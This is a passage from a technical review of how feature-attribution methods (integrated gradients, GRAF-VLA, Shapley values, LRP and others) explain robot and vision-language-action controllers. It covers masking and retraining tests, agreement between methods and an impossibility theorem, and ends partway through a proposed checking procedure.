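Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · (average of ∂τ/∂xᵢ between x̃ and x).

The integrated gradients scores sum to the output at x minus the output at x̃. Averaging the gradient along the path helps when an output has stopped rising, as in the earlier torque 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where gradient × input gave a score of zero. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is ½ and integrated gradients gives a score of 1, the same as occlusion. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is constant along the path to a reference of zero, so integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient × input.

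Yu and colleagues chose integrated gradients because it has two properties. "Sensitivity" means that an input gets a non-zero score if changing it from its reference value changes the output. "Implementation invariance" means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. They rejected guided backpropagation because it lacks sensitivity. The z+ rule lacks implementation invariance, as the tanh unit with reversed signs showed. These are good reasons, but Yu and colleagues ranked the sensors only with integrated gradients, so their experiment can't show whether the choice mattered.

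#### From scores to percentages

They set the reference to zero, approximated the average gradient with 25 points, and turned the scores into percentages in four steps:

1. For each input, take the absolute value of its score for every action and add these up.
2. Subtract the average score over all inputs and time steps, and set any score that was below average to zero.
3. Add up what remains over the whole movement.
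4. Average the results within each group, and express each average as a percentage of the sum of the nine averages.

The second step exaggerates the differences. If four inputs scored 6, 3, 2 and 1 at every time step, the average would be 3 and only the first input would keep a positive score, so its share would rise from 50% to 100%.

The last step keeps large groups from ranking higher just because they contain more inputs. If all 64 inputs scored the same, adding up the scores would give the joint positions 19% and the direction of gravity 5%, while averaging would give every group 11%. But averaging measures the importance of a typical input in a group, and an engineer deciding whether to install a sensor needs to know the importance of the whole group. Averaging can also hide one important input among unimportant ones. Body position, for example, combines height with two horizontal coordinates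 that probably matter little to a trotting robot.

Joint positions, the direction of gravity and the body's linear and angular velocities together received about 80% of the importance. The percentages varied only slightly across 12 separately trained controllers for trotting and 12 for bounding. The same groups of inputs ranked highest on rough ground and at different gait frequencies.

Joint position ranked first, perhaps partly because of the training objective. Yu and colleagues penalised the difference between target and measured joint angles, so a controller could reduce the penalty by copying its joint readings to its output. Copying would raise the score for joint position even if the gait hardly depended on it.

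#### What the retrained controllers could do

Yu and colleagues then trained new controllers on only the top-ranked groups and compared these with the original controllers on five measures. For trotting and bounding, the measures were forward speed, heading, body height, body orientation and joint torque. A third set of controllers received only the five low-ranked groups. All the trotting and bounding controllers also received a clock signal that marked the phase of the gait.

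| Skill | Sensor groups kept | Performance relative to all sensors | Result with only low-ranked sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance recovery | Joint positions, gravity | 94.7% | Similar performance, but training succeeded much less often |
| Trotting | The same, plus linear velocity | 99.1% | 11.7% of the forward speed |
| Bounding | The same, plus linear and angular velocity | 93.7% | 5.9% of the forward speed |

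The difference in speed is large, especially since the low-ranked groups contain 43 of the 64 sensor readings. The controllers trained on the low-ranked groups had heading scores 57.3% of the originals', which is little better than chance, because moving at right angles to the intended direction scores 50%. The controllers trained on the top-ranked groups still reached between 97.4% and 101.1% of the original performance when a 10 kg box was thrown at the robot.

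The percentages in the table combine the effects of two changes, fewer sensors and different starting poses. The original controllers started each training episode in a random pose, while the controllers with fewer sensors started in poses that Yu and colleagues had designed for each skill. These better starting poses may have made up for some of the missing information. Yu and colleagues also plot learning curves for the top-ranked sensors with random starting poses, and these curves separate the two changes during training.

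Balance recovery is an exception to the pattern, probably because the low-ranked groups include the foot positions relative to the body, which the robot calculates from its joint angles. A controller without joint readings can therefore still get much of the same information from the foot positions. Foot position may have ranked low only because the original network got that information from the joint readings.

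The experiment supports the top four groups as a set but gives little evidence about their order. There are 126 ways to choose four groups out of nine, and Yu and colleagues didn't compare their choice with a random one. Another attribution method could have ranked the nine groups differently and still picked the same four.

#### Usefulness and use

Retraining tests whether a sensor is useful for learning the task, not whether the original network used it. Suppose a joint has two identical encoders and the network reads only the first. A correct attribution gives the first encoder all the relevance. If we remove that encoder and retrain, the new network learns to read the second and performs just as well, so the correct attribution looks wrong.

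Conversely, a network may ignore a sensor that would have improved its performance, for instance because training stopped early. A new network trained with fewer distracting inputs may learn to use that sensor. An engineer choosing sensors for the next robot should therefore retrain, but has to keep the weights and change the inputs to find out what an existing controller relies on.

### Hiding parts of the picture while the robot works

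Agrawal and colleagues did this with Evo-1, the vision-language-action model that plans 50 actions at a time. Their method, GRAF-VLA, follows relevance through the model's attention layers. In the part of Evo-1 that produces actions, attention weights determine how much each planned action draws on each of 1,025 tokens, 1,024 for the images and text and one for the body readings. GRAF-VLA multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, and combines the results across layers and refinement steps. It scores each body reading separately by gradient × input.

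Explaining the sum of the squared actions solves the problem of negative commands. The gradient of τ² is 2τ times the gradient of τ. If we treat all the inputs of the three-input controller as body readings, the scores for q, v and p are 6 × (−3), 6 × 5 and 6 × 1, or −18, 30 and 6. Reversing the motor's sign reverses both τ and its gradient, so the scores stay the same.

GRAF-VLA then sets the negative scores to zero, which leaves 0, 30 and 6, the same proportions as the scores from guided backpropagation. The joint position again gets no relevance, although removing it would double the torque. Squaring makes this clipping consistent, because a negative score then always means that a reading made the action smaller.

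#### Masking and insertion

Agrawal and colleagues tested the image scores in two ways. In the masking test, they hid the patches with the highest relevance and let the robot attempt the task, which it should fail if the ranking is good. In the insertion test, they hid everything except the top-ranked patches, and a good ranking should let the robot succeed. They computed a new ranking each time the robot took a new picture, and the robot carried out the actions it planned from the altered picture. As a control, they hid the same number of patches at random.

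They also compared GRAF-VLA with AGVP, a simpler method that averages the attention weights from the actions to the image and ignores gradients. The table shows the version of AGVP that uses only the early layers, which did better than the all-layer version in most of the conditions shown. Each number is the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over 50 tasks in the Meta-World simulator or 40 in LIBERO.

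| Simulator and test | GRAF-VLA | AGVP | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, hide 10% | 18.8 | 35.4 | 65.8 |
| Meta-World, hide 30% | 6.6 | 17.0 | 49.2 |
| Meta-World, keep 10% | 22.2 | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| Meta-World, keep 30% | 47.8 | 22.8 | 12.6 |
| LIBERO, hide 10% | 59.5 | 41.5 | 84.5 |
| LIBERO, hide 30% | 5.2 | 1.2 | 80.5 |
| LIBERO, keep 30% | 37.0 | 56.0 | 4.8 |
| LIBERO, keep 50% | 80.2 | 80.2 | 57.2 |

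Both methods find patches that the controller needs. With 30% of the patches hidden on LIBERO, the robot succeeded 80.5% of the time when the patches were chosen at random, but only 5.2% of the time when GRAF-VLA chose them. The random comparison is essential because hiding any large part of a picture can cause failures.

It is less clear which of the two methods is better. GRAF-VLA did better on Meta-World, while AGVP did better on LIBERO when few patches were hidden or kept. Agrawal and colleagues tuned GRAF-VLA's settings on this kind of test, using separate random seeds, but left AGVP at its published settings.

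A control mask should ideally match the hidden region in shape as well as size, since scattered gaps may leave an object recognisable. *See like a Robot* (2026) tests both kinds of control on a controller whose input image stores a position in space for each pixel. Hiding the robot and the target object lowered success on eight pick-and-place tasks. Success was 51.5% with a mask of the same shape in an irrelevant place and 52.5% with the same number of scattered pixels hidden, so shape made little difference in this experiment. Because the masks followed the known objects instead of the study's gradient maps, the experiment confirms that the region matters but does not test how the maps rank the pixels.

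Agrawal and colleagues changed only the images, so GRAF-VLA's scores for the body readings remain untested. The scores for the highlighted corners of the picture are also untested. They expect that hiding these corners would have little effect, because the model uses those positions for information about the whole scene and not for what the camera saw there. A patch's relevance score can therefore be correct even if masking the patch has little effect.

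### Effects that appear later in the movement

Agrawal and colleagues also measured how much hiding patches changed the planned actions, without letting the robot carry out the changed plan. On Meta-World, hiding 60% of the patches changed the actions by 20.42 on average when GRAF-VLA selected the patches and by 22.07 when AGVP did. AGVP had a slightly larger effect at every masking level between 20% and 80%. But when the robot acted on the altered images, hiding the patches GRAF-VLA selected caused far more failures at 10% and 30% masking. This is likely because some errors have worse consequences than others. The robot can correct a hand that is a centimetre off course in mid-air, but the same error during a grasp can make it drop the object.

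In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour, which is the action it chooses, and explaining an outcome, which is what follows from its actions, such as the reward it collects. They argue that earlier work with Shapley values often confused the two and never explained outcomes. Deep Taylor decomposition, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation all explain behaviour in this sense, because they start from a single output of the network.

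To explain a task's outcome, Kim and Park divide the task into phases at the points where the robot's actions change abruptly, and treat each type of input during each phase as a separate block. Five phases and four types of input (two cameras, body readings and the instruction) give 20 blocks. Kim and Park begin with every block replaced and restore the blocks one at a time in a random order, running the whole task after each change. A block's Shapley value is the average change in success when they restore it.

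The experiments used 128 random orders per task, so a task with 20 blocks requires 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs. Trying every combination would require more than a million. Even 2,688 runs are practical only in simulation, whereas a gradient needs one backward pass.

Restoring blocks in many orders shows the importance of inputs that can replace each other. Suppose a robot can find an object with either the wrist camera early on or the outside camera later. Removing one camera doesn't make the robot fail, but removing both does. A method that removes one block at a time therefore gives both a score of zero. In Kim and Park's deletion test, their ranking was not clearly better than the one-at-a-time ranking. When they kept only the top-ranked blocks and replaced all the others, their ranking scored 0.104 and the one-at-a-time ranking scored 0.017. Both scores are low because a few blocks are rarely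 enough to complete a task.

#### How later inputs compensate

Kim and Park also report that later inputs matter more when earlier ones are missing. Among 1,046 pairs of blocks, restoring the later block raised the success rate by 0.025 if the earlier one was intact and by 0.082 if it was not, a ratio of 3.3. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because they had selected those pairs for showing this pattern. In new runs on 38 of the strongest cases, which give a fairer figure, the later block's effect was still larger by 0.066 when the earlier one was missing, so the compensation is real but modest.

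The robot can succeed without returning to its normal path. In the pairs where one input could compensate for another, the hand's average distance from that path grew from 2.4 cm to 10.5 cm over the movement. In 62.5% of those pairs that Kim and Park examined for recovery, the later input helped the robot complete the task without bringing the hand back to its normal path.

This limits what an attribution from a normal run can show. Kim and Choi's relevance curves, for example, describe the inputs along the path the arm took with all its sensors working. If a camera fails, the arm moves to positions where the controller may rely on its inputs differently. Kim and Park's own results are similarly limited, because they define the phases from one successful run per task and study one controller in one simulator.

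### Inputs that affect a controller without guiding it

A controller can depend on an input without using its content as an engineer expects. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed this with written instructions in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They placed several objects within reach of a simulated robot and changed the instruction to name a different one. Across four controllers, the robot went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the controllers behaved similarly on real robots.

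The controllers did process the instruction. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence on the same tasks, the success rate of one controller, GR00T N1.7, fell from 98.5% to 52.8%. They also trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activity of two of the controllers, which identified the newly named object almost perfectly. So these two networks encoded which object was named, but that information rarely determined what the robot picked up.

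A removal test alone would have been misleading here. Success falls sharply when nonsense replaces the instruction, which suggests that the robot follows instructions, but the drop may come partly from the strange sentence disturbing the controller, whatever task it has learned. Changing the instruction to another valid one is a better test because the engineer can predict what a robot that follows instructions would do.

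Relevance shares have the same weakness. Using an attention-based measure, Jiang and colleagues found that the instruction supplied 25.6% to 27.9% of the contribution to the actions of another controller, π0.5, in the LIBERO simulator. When the instruction was changed, the controller still went for the original object in 86.5% of trials. A share of about a quarter could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the controller follows its instructions. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism behind the failure.

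*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that researchers seldom run such checks. It surveyed 90 papers on trained agents and collected 46 claims that relied on heatmaps, all about Atari video games. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had support from a further experiment.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations themselves. One was a common account of Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. One agent's heatmap highlighted the tunnel, but when they moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the highlighting did not move with the tunnel as it should have. It seemed to depend on where the tunnel was on the screen.

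In Amidar, a maze game, the heatmap highlighted the displayed score, so the agent might have been using the score to track its progress. Atrey and colleagues held the displayed score constant, reset it repeatedly, randomized it or made it count down. The agent earned less in every case, by different amounts, while the heatmap's intensity over the score hardly changed. The heatmap correctly indicated that the score affected the agent, but it didn't show which changes would hurt the agent's performance most.

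Atrey and colleagues made these changes in the game's internal state, and the game then drew the new picture. They contrast this with blurring or painting over pixels, which produces pictures that the game could never show. On a robot, the equivalent is to move the object instead of hiding it in the image, as in Kim and Choi's moving-target experiment.

### Sensors that cannot change separately

Replacing body readings is harder than replacing pixels because the readings constrain one another. Several of the A1's readings also can't be zero. The direction of gravity is a vector of length 1, so its components can't all be zero, and the knees only bend between 52.5° and 154.5°. Since the joint angles determine where the feet are, setting only the angles to zero gives the controller a physically impossible combination of joint angles and foot positions.

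Integrated gradients has the same problem when the reference is zero. It changes all the readings together in a straight line towards zero, but many points on that line are impossible for the robot. Training never included such inputs, so the gradients there can be arbitrary, yet they count as much as the gradients near the real posture. If the controller received the raw knee angles, a knee held at 90° would also have its average gradient multiplied by 1.57, its angle in radians, even if it never moved. This could be another reason why joint position ranked first.

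An impossible or unfamiliar reading can make a useless sensor look important. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) describes this problem on a two-armed robot whose task needed only one arm. The unused arm had hardly moved in the training demonstrations. One team kept that arm's readings among the controller's inputs, and small displacements of the arm could eventually destabilise the whole controller, sometimes until the robot collapsed. A test that set those readings to zero might have shown that the task depended on them, even though they contained no information the task required.

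#### Choosing a replacement

There are several alternatives to zeroing a single sensor, each with a weakness:

- **Use an average reading.** Kim and Park replace the body readings with their average over many runs. Each value is then ordinary, but the combination may still be impossible, or may contradict what the camera sees. They also repeated their analysis with other replacements, and the rankings had correlations between 0.734 and 0.816. But only the replacements for the images changed, so the check doesn't cover the body readings.
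- **Replace a whole group at once.** *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) sets all 82 body and command inputs to zero at recorded moments of a walk and measures how far the action changes. The joints can't contradict the velocities if both are zero. However, this also removes the user's commands and the controller's previous actions, so the result can't be attributed to the sensors alone.
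- **Borrow a reading from another run.** *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) studies legged robots that imitate recorded motions. Two encoders, here meaning parts of the network that summarise the motion, feed the controller. The experiment runs 1,000 simulated robots and shuffles one encoder's output among them at every step. Each value is one that the encoder really produced, but it belongs to a different moment from the other inputs.

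Moving the robot's body, much as Atrey and colleagues changed the game itself, keeps all the sensor readings consistent, but they change together, so the experiment can't show which one the controller used. To separate two sensors that always agree, we have to make them disagree, which gives the controller inputs it doesn't normally receive. Real faults also do this. If an encoder slips, the controller receives a joint angle that contradicts its other readings, so an engineer who wants to know how the robot would handle that fault should test it with the same contradiction.

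#### Direct and indirect effects on a robotic lever

Shapley values also require a rule for filling in missing inputs. The usual marginal version draws the missing readings from recorded data as if they were independent of the known ones. A causal version accounts for how changing one reading would change others.

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared causal and marginal Shapley values on a real arm that pushes or pulls a lever. The controller had eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from hand to lever, and the lever's current and desired angles. In most cases, the marginal values gave more weight to the distances, while the causal values gave more to the joint angles. While the arm was pulling the lever, the two distances received over half of the total marginal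 score for three of the four actions.

This is because the joint angles determine where the hand is. Suppose a torque equals 2d, where d is the distance to the lever, and d always equals the joint angle q in suitable units. The controller receives both readings but uses only d. Each reading is now 1 and has an average of 0, so there is a torque of 2 to divide between them.

- In the marginal version, knowing q alone tells us nothing about d, so the expected torque stays at 0. The scores are 0 for q and 2 for d.
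- In the causal version, setting q to 1 also moves the hand and makes d equal to 1, so the expected torque rises to 2. Setting d to 1 directly has the same effect. If we add q first, it gets all the credit, and if we add it second, it gets none. Each reading scores 1 on average.

This supports the suspicion in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* that the independence assumption lowered the joint angles' scores. But those scores may still have been correct for a network that relied on the distances.

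Remman and colleagues prefer the causal version because its results agree better with human intuition, which is a weak standard. The causal version has problems even by that standard. When the arm grasped the lever, the method gave the lever's present angle the lowest score overall, although the controller needs the lever's position to grasp it. Remman and colleagues think the method assigned some of the lever angle's credit to the joint angles. They also had to specify which readings influence which others, and their software forced them to include an influence of the joint angles on the gripper that may not exist.

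The axioms of the Shapley value don't determine whether to use marginal or causal scores. One axiom requires a score of zero for an input that never makes a difference. The marginal version satisfies it by giving q a score of zero, since the network in the example ignores q. The causal version also satisfies it, because it lets q move the hand, which changes the expected torque. As Beechey and colleagues explain, a trained model gives an output only when all its inputs are known, so anyone who computes Shapley values must first decide how the model would behave without some of them. The marginal scores are relevant for an engineer worried only about an error in the distance calculation. If the joint encoder itself might fail, and the robot calculates the distance from it, the causal scores are the better guide because the error would reach the controller through both readings.

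## What agreement between methods can show

Interventions take many runs of a robot or simulator, so engineers often compute a second attribution with another method instead and see whether it matches the first. A match is good evidence only if the two methods would probably have disagreed if either were wrong. Two methods that drop the same part of the signal can agree while both miss the same sensor.

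### Measuring agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement between two explanations. All but one said that the score values from different methods are not directly comparable. They look instead at which inputs come top, in what order, and whether each one raises or lowers the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them are:

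- **Spearman rank correlation.** Rank the inputs under each method. If dᵢ is the difference between input i's two ranks and n is the number of inputs, the correlation is 1 − 6·Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), as long as no inputs tie. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.
- **Top-k overlap.** Take the k inputs with the largest scores under each method, ignoring signs, and find the fraction that appear in both lists.
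- **Sign agreement.** Count an input in the overlap only if both methods also give it the same sign.
- **Pairwise rank agreement.** Find the fraction of all pairs of inputs that both methods put in the same order.

The other two measures are stricter. One requires a top input to have the same position in both lists, and the other also requires the same sign.

In the three-input controller worked by hand, guided backpropagation (GBP) multiplied by the input ranks the inputs by size in the order v, p, q, and the z+ rule ranks them p, v, q. The rank differences are 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − 6·2/24 = 0.5. The table gives the results for every pair of methods.

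| Methods compared | Spearman | Top-2 overlap | Sign agreement, top 2 | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBP × input and z+ rule | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Gradient × input and occlusion | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Gradient × input and GBP × input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 |
| GBP × input and occlusion | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 of 3 |
| Gradient × input and z+ rule | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 of 3 |
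| z+ rule and occlusion | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 of 3 |

The first two rows are identical, so the two filtered methods agree with each other exactly as well as the two unfiltered ones do. But GBP and the z+ rule both rank the joint position last because they leave out h₃, the unit through which joint position lowers the torque. These measures use only the scores, not the controller, so they can't show whether two methods agree because they are correct or because they make the same omission.

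The result also depends on how we rank the inputs, which the table orders by the absolute value of their scores. If we order them from most positive to most negative instead, GBP and occlusion both give v, p, q, and their correlation rises from −0.5 to 1. Both methods then rank the joint position last, although GBP's score of 0 means it has no effect and occlusion's −3 means it has a large opposing effect.

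Chance can produce fairly high agreement scores. Two random orders of three inputs correlate at 0.5 or more half the time. For random rankings of n inputs, top-k overlap averages k/n, which is 67% for the top two of three inputs and 71% for the top five of seven.

Some authors use "agreement" for a comparison with the agent rather than between methods. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) predicts a game-playing agent's action from the attribution scores and defines agreement as how often the prediction matches the real action. Perturbation-based methods did best on this measure. This is different evidence from agreement between methods, because two methods that miss the same features don't raise each other's score.

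### What comparisons have found

Of the 25 data scientists, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement on eight models and four datasets of tables, text and images. They compared the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They also compared LIME and KernelSHAP, which fit a simple model to the outputs for many altered inputs. They did not test deep Taylor decomposition, relative attributing propagation (RAP) or GBP.

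One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network that predicted their risk group, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. We would expect this because only the second pair multiplies by the input or by its distance from a reference, which makes its scores global rather than local. Much of the disagreement on this dataset may therefore come from comparing local scores with global ones.

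For images, the results ranged from strong agreement to almost none. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the inputs were superpixels, patches that follow the outlines in a picture. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units matters, which is plausible, but the two comparisons differ in methods as well as units. LIME and KernelSHAP work in similar ways, while integrated gradients is a global method and SmoothGrad a local one. To isolate the effect of grouping, one would have to sum the integrated gradients and SmoothGrad pixel scores over the superpixels and compare them again.

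#### Trained agents

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* mainly uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to study trained agents. For comparison, it repeats key results with the gradient, SmoothGrad and a method that blurs small patches of the picture. It also checks some results by intervention.

In the game Breakout, LRP gave the bricks about 60% of the relevance in agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. All four attribution methods showed that the DQN and QR-DQN agents relied strongly on the bricks. When the experimenters changed the bricks' colour, these agents lost nearly all of their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. In this case, the colour change confirmed that the result the methods agreed on was correct.

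The methods agreed much less on the size of each share. SmoothGrad made the bricks look more important in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did. On a custom version of Pong, the gradient, SmoothGrad and blurring each put more than 60% of their relevance on the background, whereas LRP put more on the balls and paddles. Part of this difference may arise because the methods did not explain exactly the same quantity. The LRP version weights each unit in the last hidden layer by its relevance to the output, but the other three explain that layer's activity without such weights.

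The task closest to robot control used a simulated human arm that pressed coloured buttons, with both vision and body readings as inputs. The buttons received more relevance in agents trained with moving buttons than in agents trained with fixed ones. This difference was statistically significant with LRP (p = 0.009). The gradient showed a difference in the same direction, but its test was inconclusive. Judging by these experiments, a comparison such as "this controller relies on the camera more than that one" is more likely to hold across methods than an exact figure such as "the camera's share is 30%".

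#### When the comparison itself reverses

Even the comparative claim can fail. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much each network's heatmaps changed during fine-tuning. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly before and after fine-tuning. Their main measure was the overlap between the old and new highlighted regions, where 1 means no change.

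| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Pattern correlation, LayerCAM | Pattern correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are two gradient-based heatmap methods. InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks change places, though Elangovan and Ting call the change a complete reversal.

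Their other results show an even larger reversal. ResNet50V2 comes last on overlap, but it is the most stable network under both methods when measured by pattern correlation, which compares the full heatmaps instead of the highlighted regions. The ranking of the networks therefore depends at least as much on the measure as on the method.

Elangovan and Ting argue that anyone who uses a single method should limit their claims to that method, though they don't argue that methods must agree. For a robot, the claim "fine-tuning did not change which sensors the controller uses" would become "fine-tuning did not change the z+ scores".

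### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether we can use a score to predict how the output would change if we changed an input slightly. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output over a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

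The problem already appears with one input. Suppose the joint position q is 1, the reference is 0, and we have three different controllers:

| Torque | Score of q under any complete method | Effect of a small rise in q |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(q) | 1 | The torque rises |
| ReLU(2q) − ReLU(2q − 1) | 1 | The torque stays the same |
| ReLU(3q) − ReLU(4q − 2) | 1 | The torque falls |

All three torques are 0 at the reference and 1 at the present reading, so completeness fixes the score at 1. The score correctly describes the difference between those two postures, but it doesn't show how the torque behaves near the present one.

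The theorem extends this to many inputs. Take any two ways in which the output might respond to small changes in one input, such as rising and falling, and any test that tries to tell them apart from the scores alone. The test's sensitivity is how often it detects the second behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is how often it accepts the first when that is present. With both measured on the least favourable models, the theorem states that

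specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Guessing achieves the same, as with a coin flip, which has a sensitivity and a specificity of one half. The result holds for any rich enough class of models, including ReLU networks of moderate size.

In one step of their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues take any score and any local behaviour and construct a model that behaves that way and gets that score from every complete and linear method. Integrated gradients and SHAP therefore give the input the same score on such a model, but their agreement doesn't show whether changing the input would raise or lower the output.

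The theorem does not compare methods with one another, so Sarpong and Commey go beyond what it states when they cite it as showing that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable.

The theorem doesn't cover the three methods in the robot-arm study either. GBP is not complete. The z+ rule is not linear. For a torque of 5v − 3q with both readings at 1, it gives v a score of 2, although it would give v a score of 5 for the 5v term alone. RAP gives v a score of 1.25 for the same torque, so it is not linear either. Being outside the theorem's scope is not a reason to prefer these methods, however, because they fail for other reasons.

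The plain gradient also falls outside the theorem, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. The theorem does not establish whether ordinary trained networks are as unfavourable as the ones in the proof, but their experiments suggest that many are. On eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing when used to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

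Their remedy is to define the question and then run the model many times. In the experiments, they found the true local behaviour by setting one input to 20 evenly spaced values around its current value. Doing this for each of an arm's 14 joint readings takes 280 network evaluations for a single moment, or 14 seconds at the PR2's rate of 20 per second.

Some of a robot controller's inputs, such as joint angles and hand position, carry overlapping information. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but that scores for whole groups can succeed. This is a reason to score overlapping sensors together, though a group score can't show which of them the controller used.

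### A warning or an answer to a different question

Krishna and colleagues regard disagreement as a warning, partly because people have no good way to resolve it. They showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one to rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition.

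Sarpong and Commey argue instead that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense. They say a method's scores depend on up to five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to conserve when working back through the network. Methods based on different choices should give different scores, so choosing between them is a modelling decision, and researchers should report these choices along with the result.

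This explains many disagreements. For example, an engineer who knows the definitions of gradient × input and occlusion could have predicted that they would score the velocity differently in the three-input controller.

Not every disagreement is harmless. When we strengthened the inhibition in that controller, the z+ rule gave the image feature 80% of the relevance, although changing the feature between 0 and 1 did not change the torque. It is hard to see what property of the robot that 80% could measure. The randomisation experiments suggest that a filtered method may rank the sensors identically for every joint, in which case the ranking does not explain any particular joint. A disagreement is harmless if we can derive it from the two methods' definitions and have a use for both answers, and is a warning otherwise.

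Treating low agreement as a defect to remove is risky as well. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a network. The training may produce a simpler network that really is easier to explain. But once developers have trained for agreement, that agreement is no longer much evidence that the explanations are right.

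### How much the robot-arm agreement is worth

Kim and Choi found that all three methods ranked the three sensor groups in the same order for both door opening and the Baxter robot, with joint position first. Three groups can be ordered in six ways, so three unrelated methods would agree by chance only once in 36 times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but these methods are related.

As Kim and Choi describe them, all three scores depend on the size of the readings, so their curves can match even on an untrained controller. Suppose that during a movement the joint positions grow from 0.1 to 1 while an equal number of velocities shrink from 1 to 0.1. On a controller with random weights, velocity's share of the joint relevance would fall from about 91% to 9% under the z+ rule, and from about 99% to 1% under GBP × input.

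Summing over large groups also hides disagreement. For example, one method could score seven joint positions from 1 to 7 in order, while another scores the same positions from 7 to 1. If both methods score each of the seven velocities 1, position gets 28/35, or 80%, under both. The bar charts would match, although the rank correlation between the methods' joint-position scores is −1. Kim and Choi also add up the joints' torques and average over time, which may cancel further differences.

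None of the methods identifies opposing evidence as opposing. The agreement between RAP and the z+ rule is the most informative part of the result, because RAP can give a large score to an input that opposes a torque. If the two methods give the sensor groups matching shares of relevance, the opposing contributions may be small or may be spread across the groups in similar proportions to the supporting ones. The published charts allow this comparison only for door opening.

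The agreement of the three methods is reasonable evidence that the ranking of inputs in the door-opening task does not depend on how one method normalises, but weak evidence that the controller needs the joint positions more than the camera. To test whether it does, an unfiltered method, a randomised controller and a test that removes each input would each have been more useful than a third similar method.

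### A checking procedure

Recent studies have begun to combine agreement with other evidence. In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) compare several attribution methods on models that classify brain recordings. They also remove the top-ranked parts of the signal and measure how far the model's confidence falls. A similar procedure for a robot controller could have six steps.

1. **Match the quantities.** Explain the same torque with every method, and explain −τ in all of them if the torque is negative. Use the same scaling of the inputs, the same reference posture and the same groups. Decide whether to add or average within groups, and whether to keep the signs.

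2. **Write down what would count against the explanation.** Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, criticise explanations that no result could contradict, and start from stated hypotheses about a factory-scheduling agent. Their hypotheses come partly from expert knowledge, so a match may only show that the scores look sensible. A prediction about behaviour is better, such as "the arm will miss if we freeze the camera image in the first second".

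3. **Choose methods that can disagree.** Include at least one unfiltered method, such as gradient × input, and one intervention, such as occlusion. On a ReLU controller, gradient × input and the basic LRP rule count as one method.

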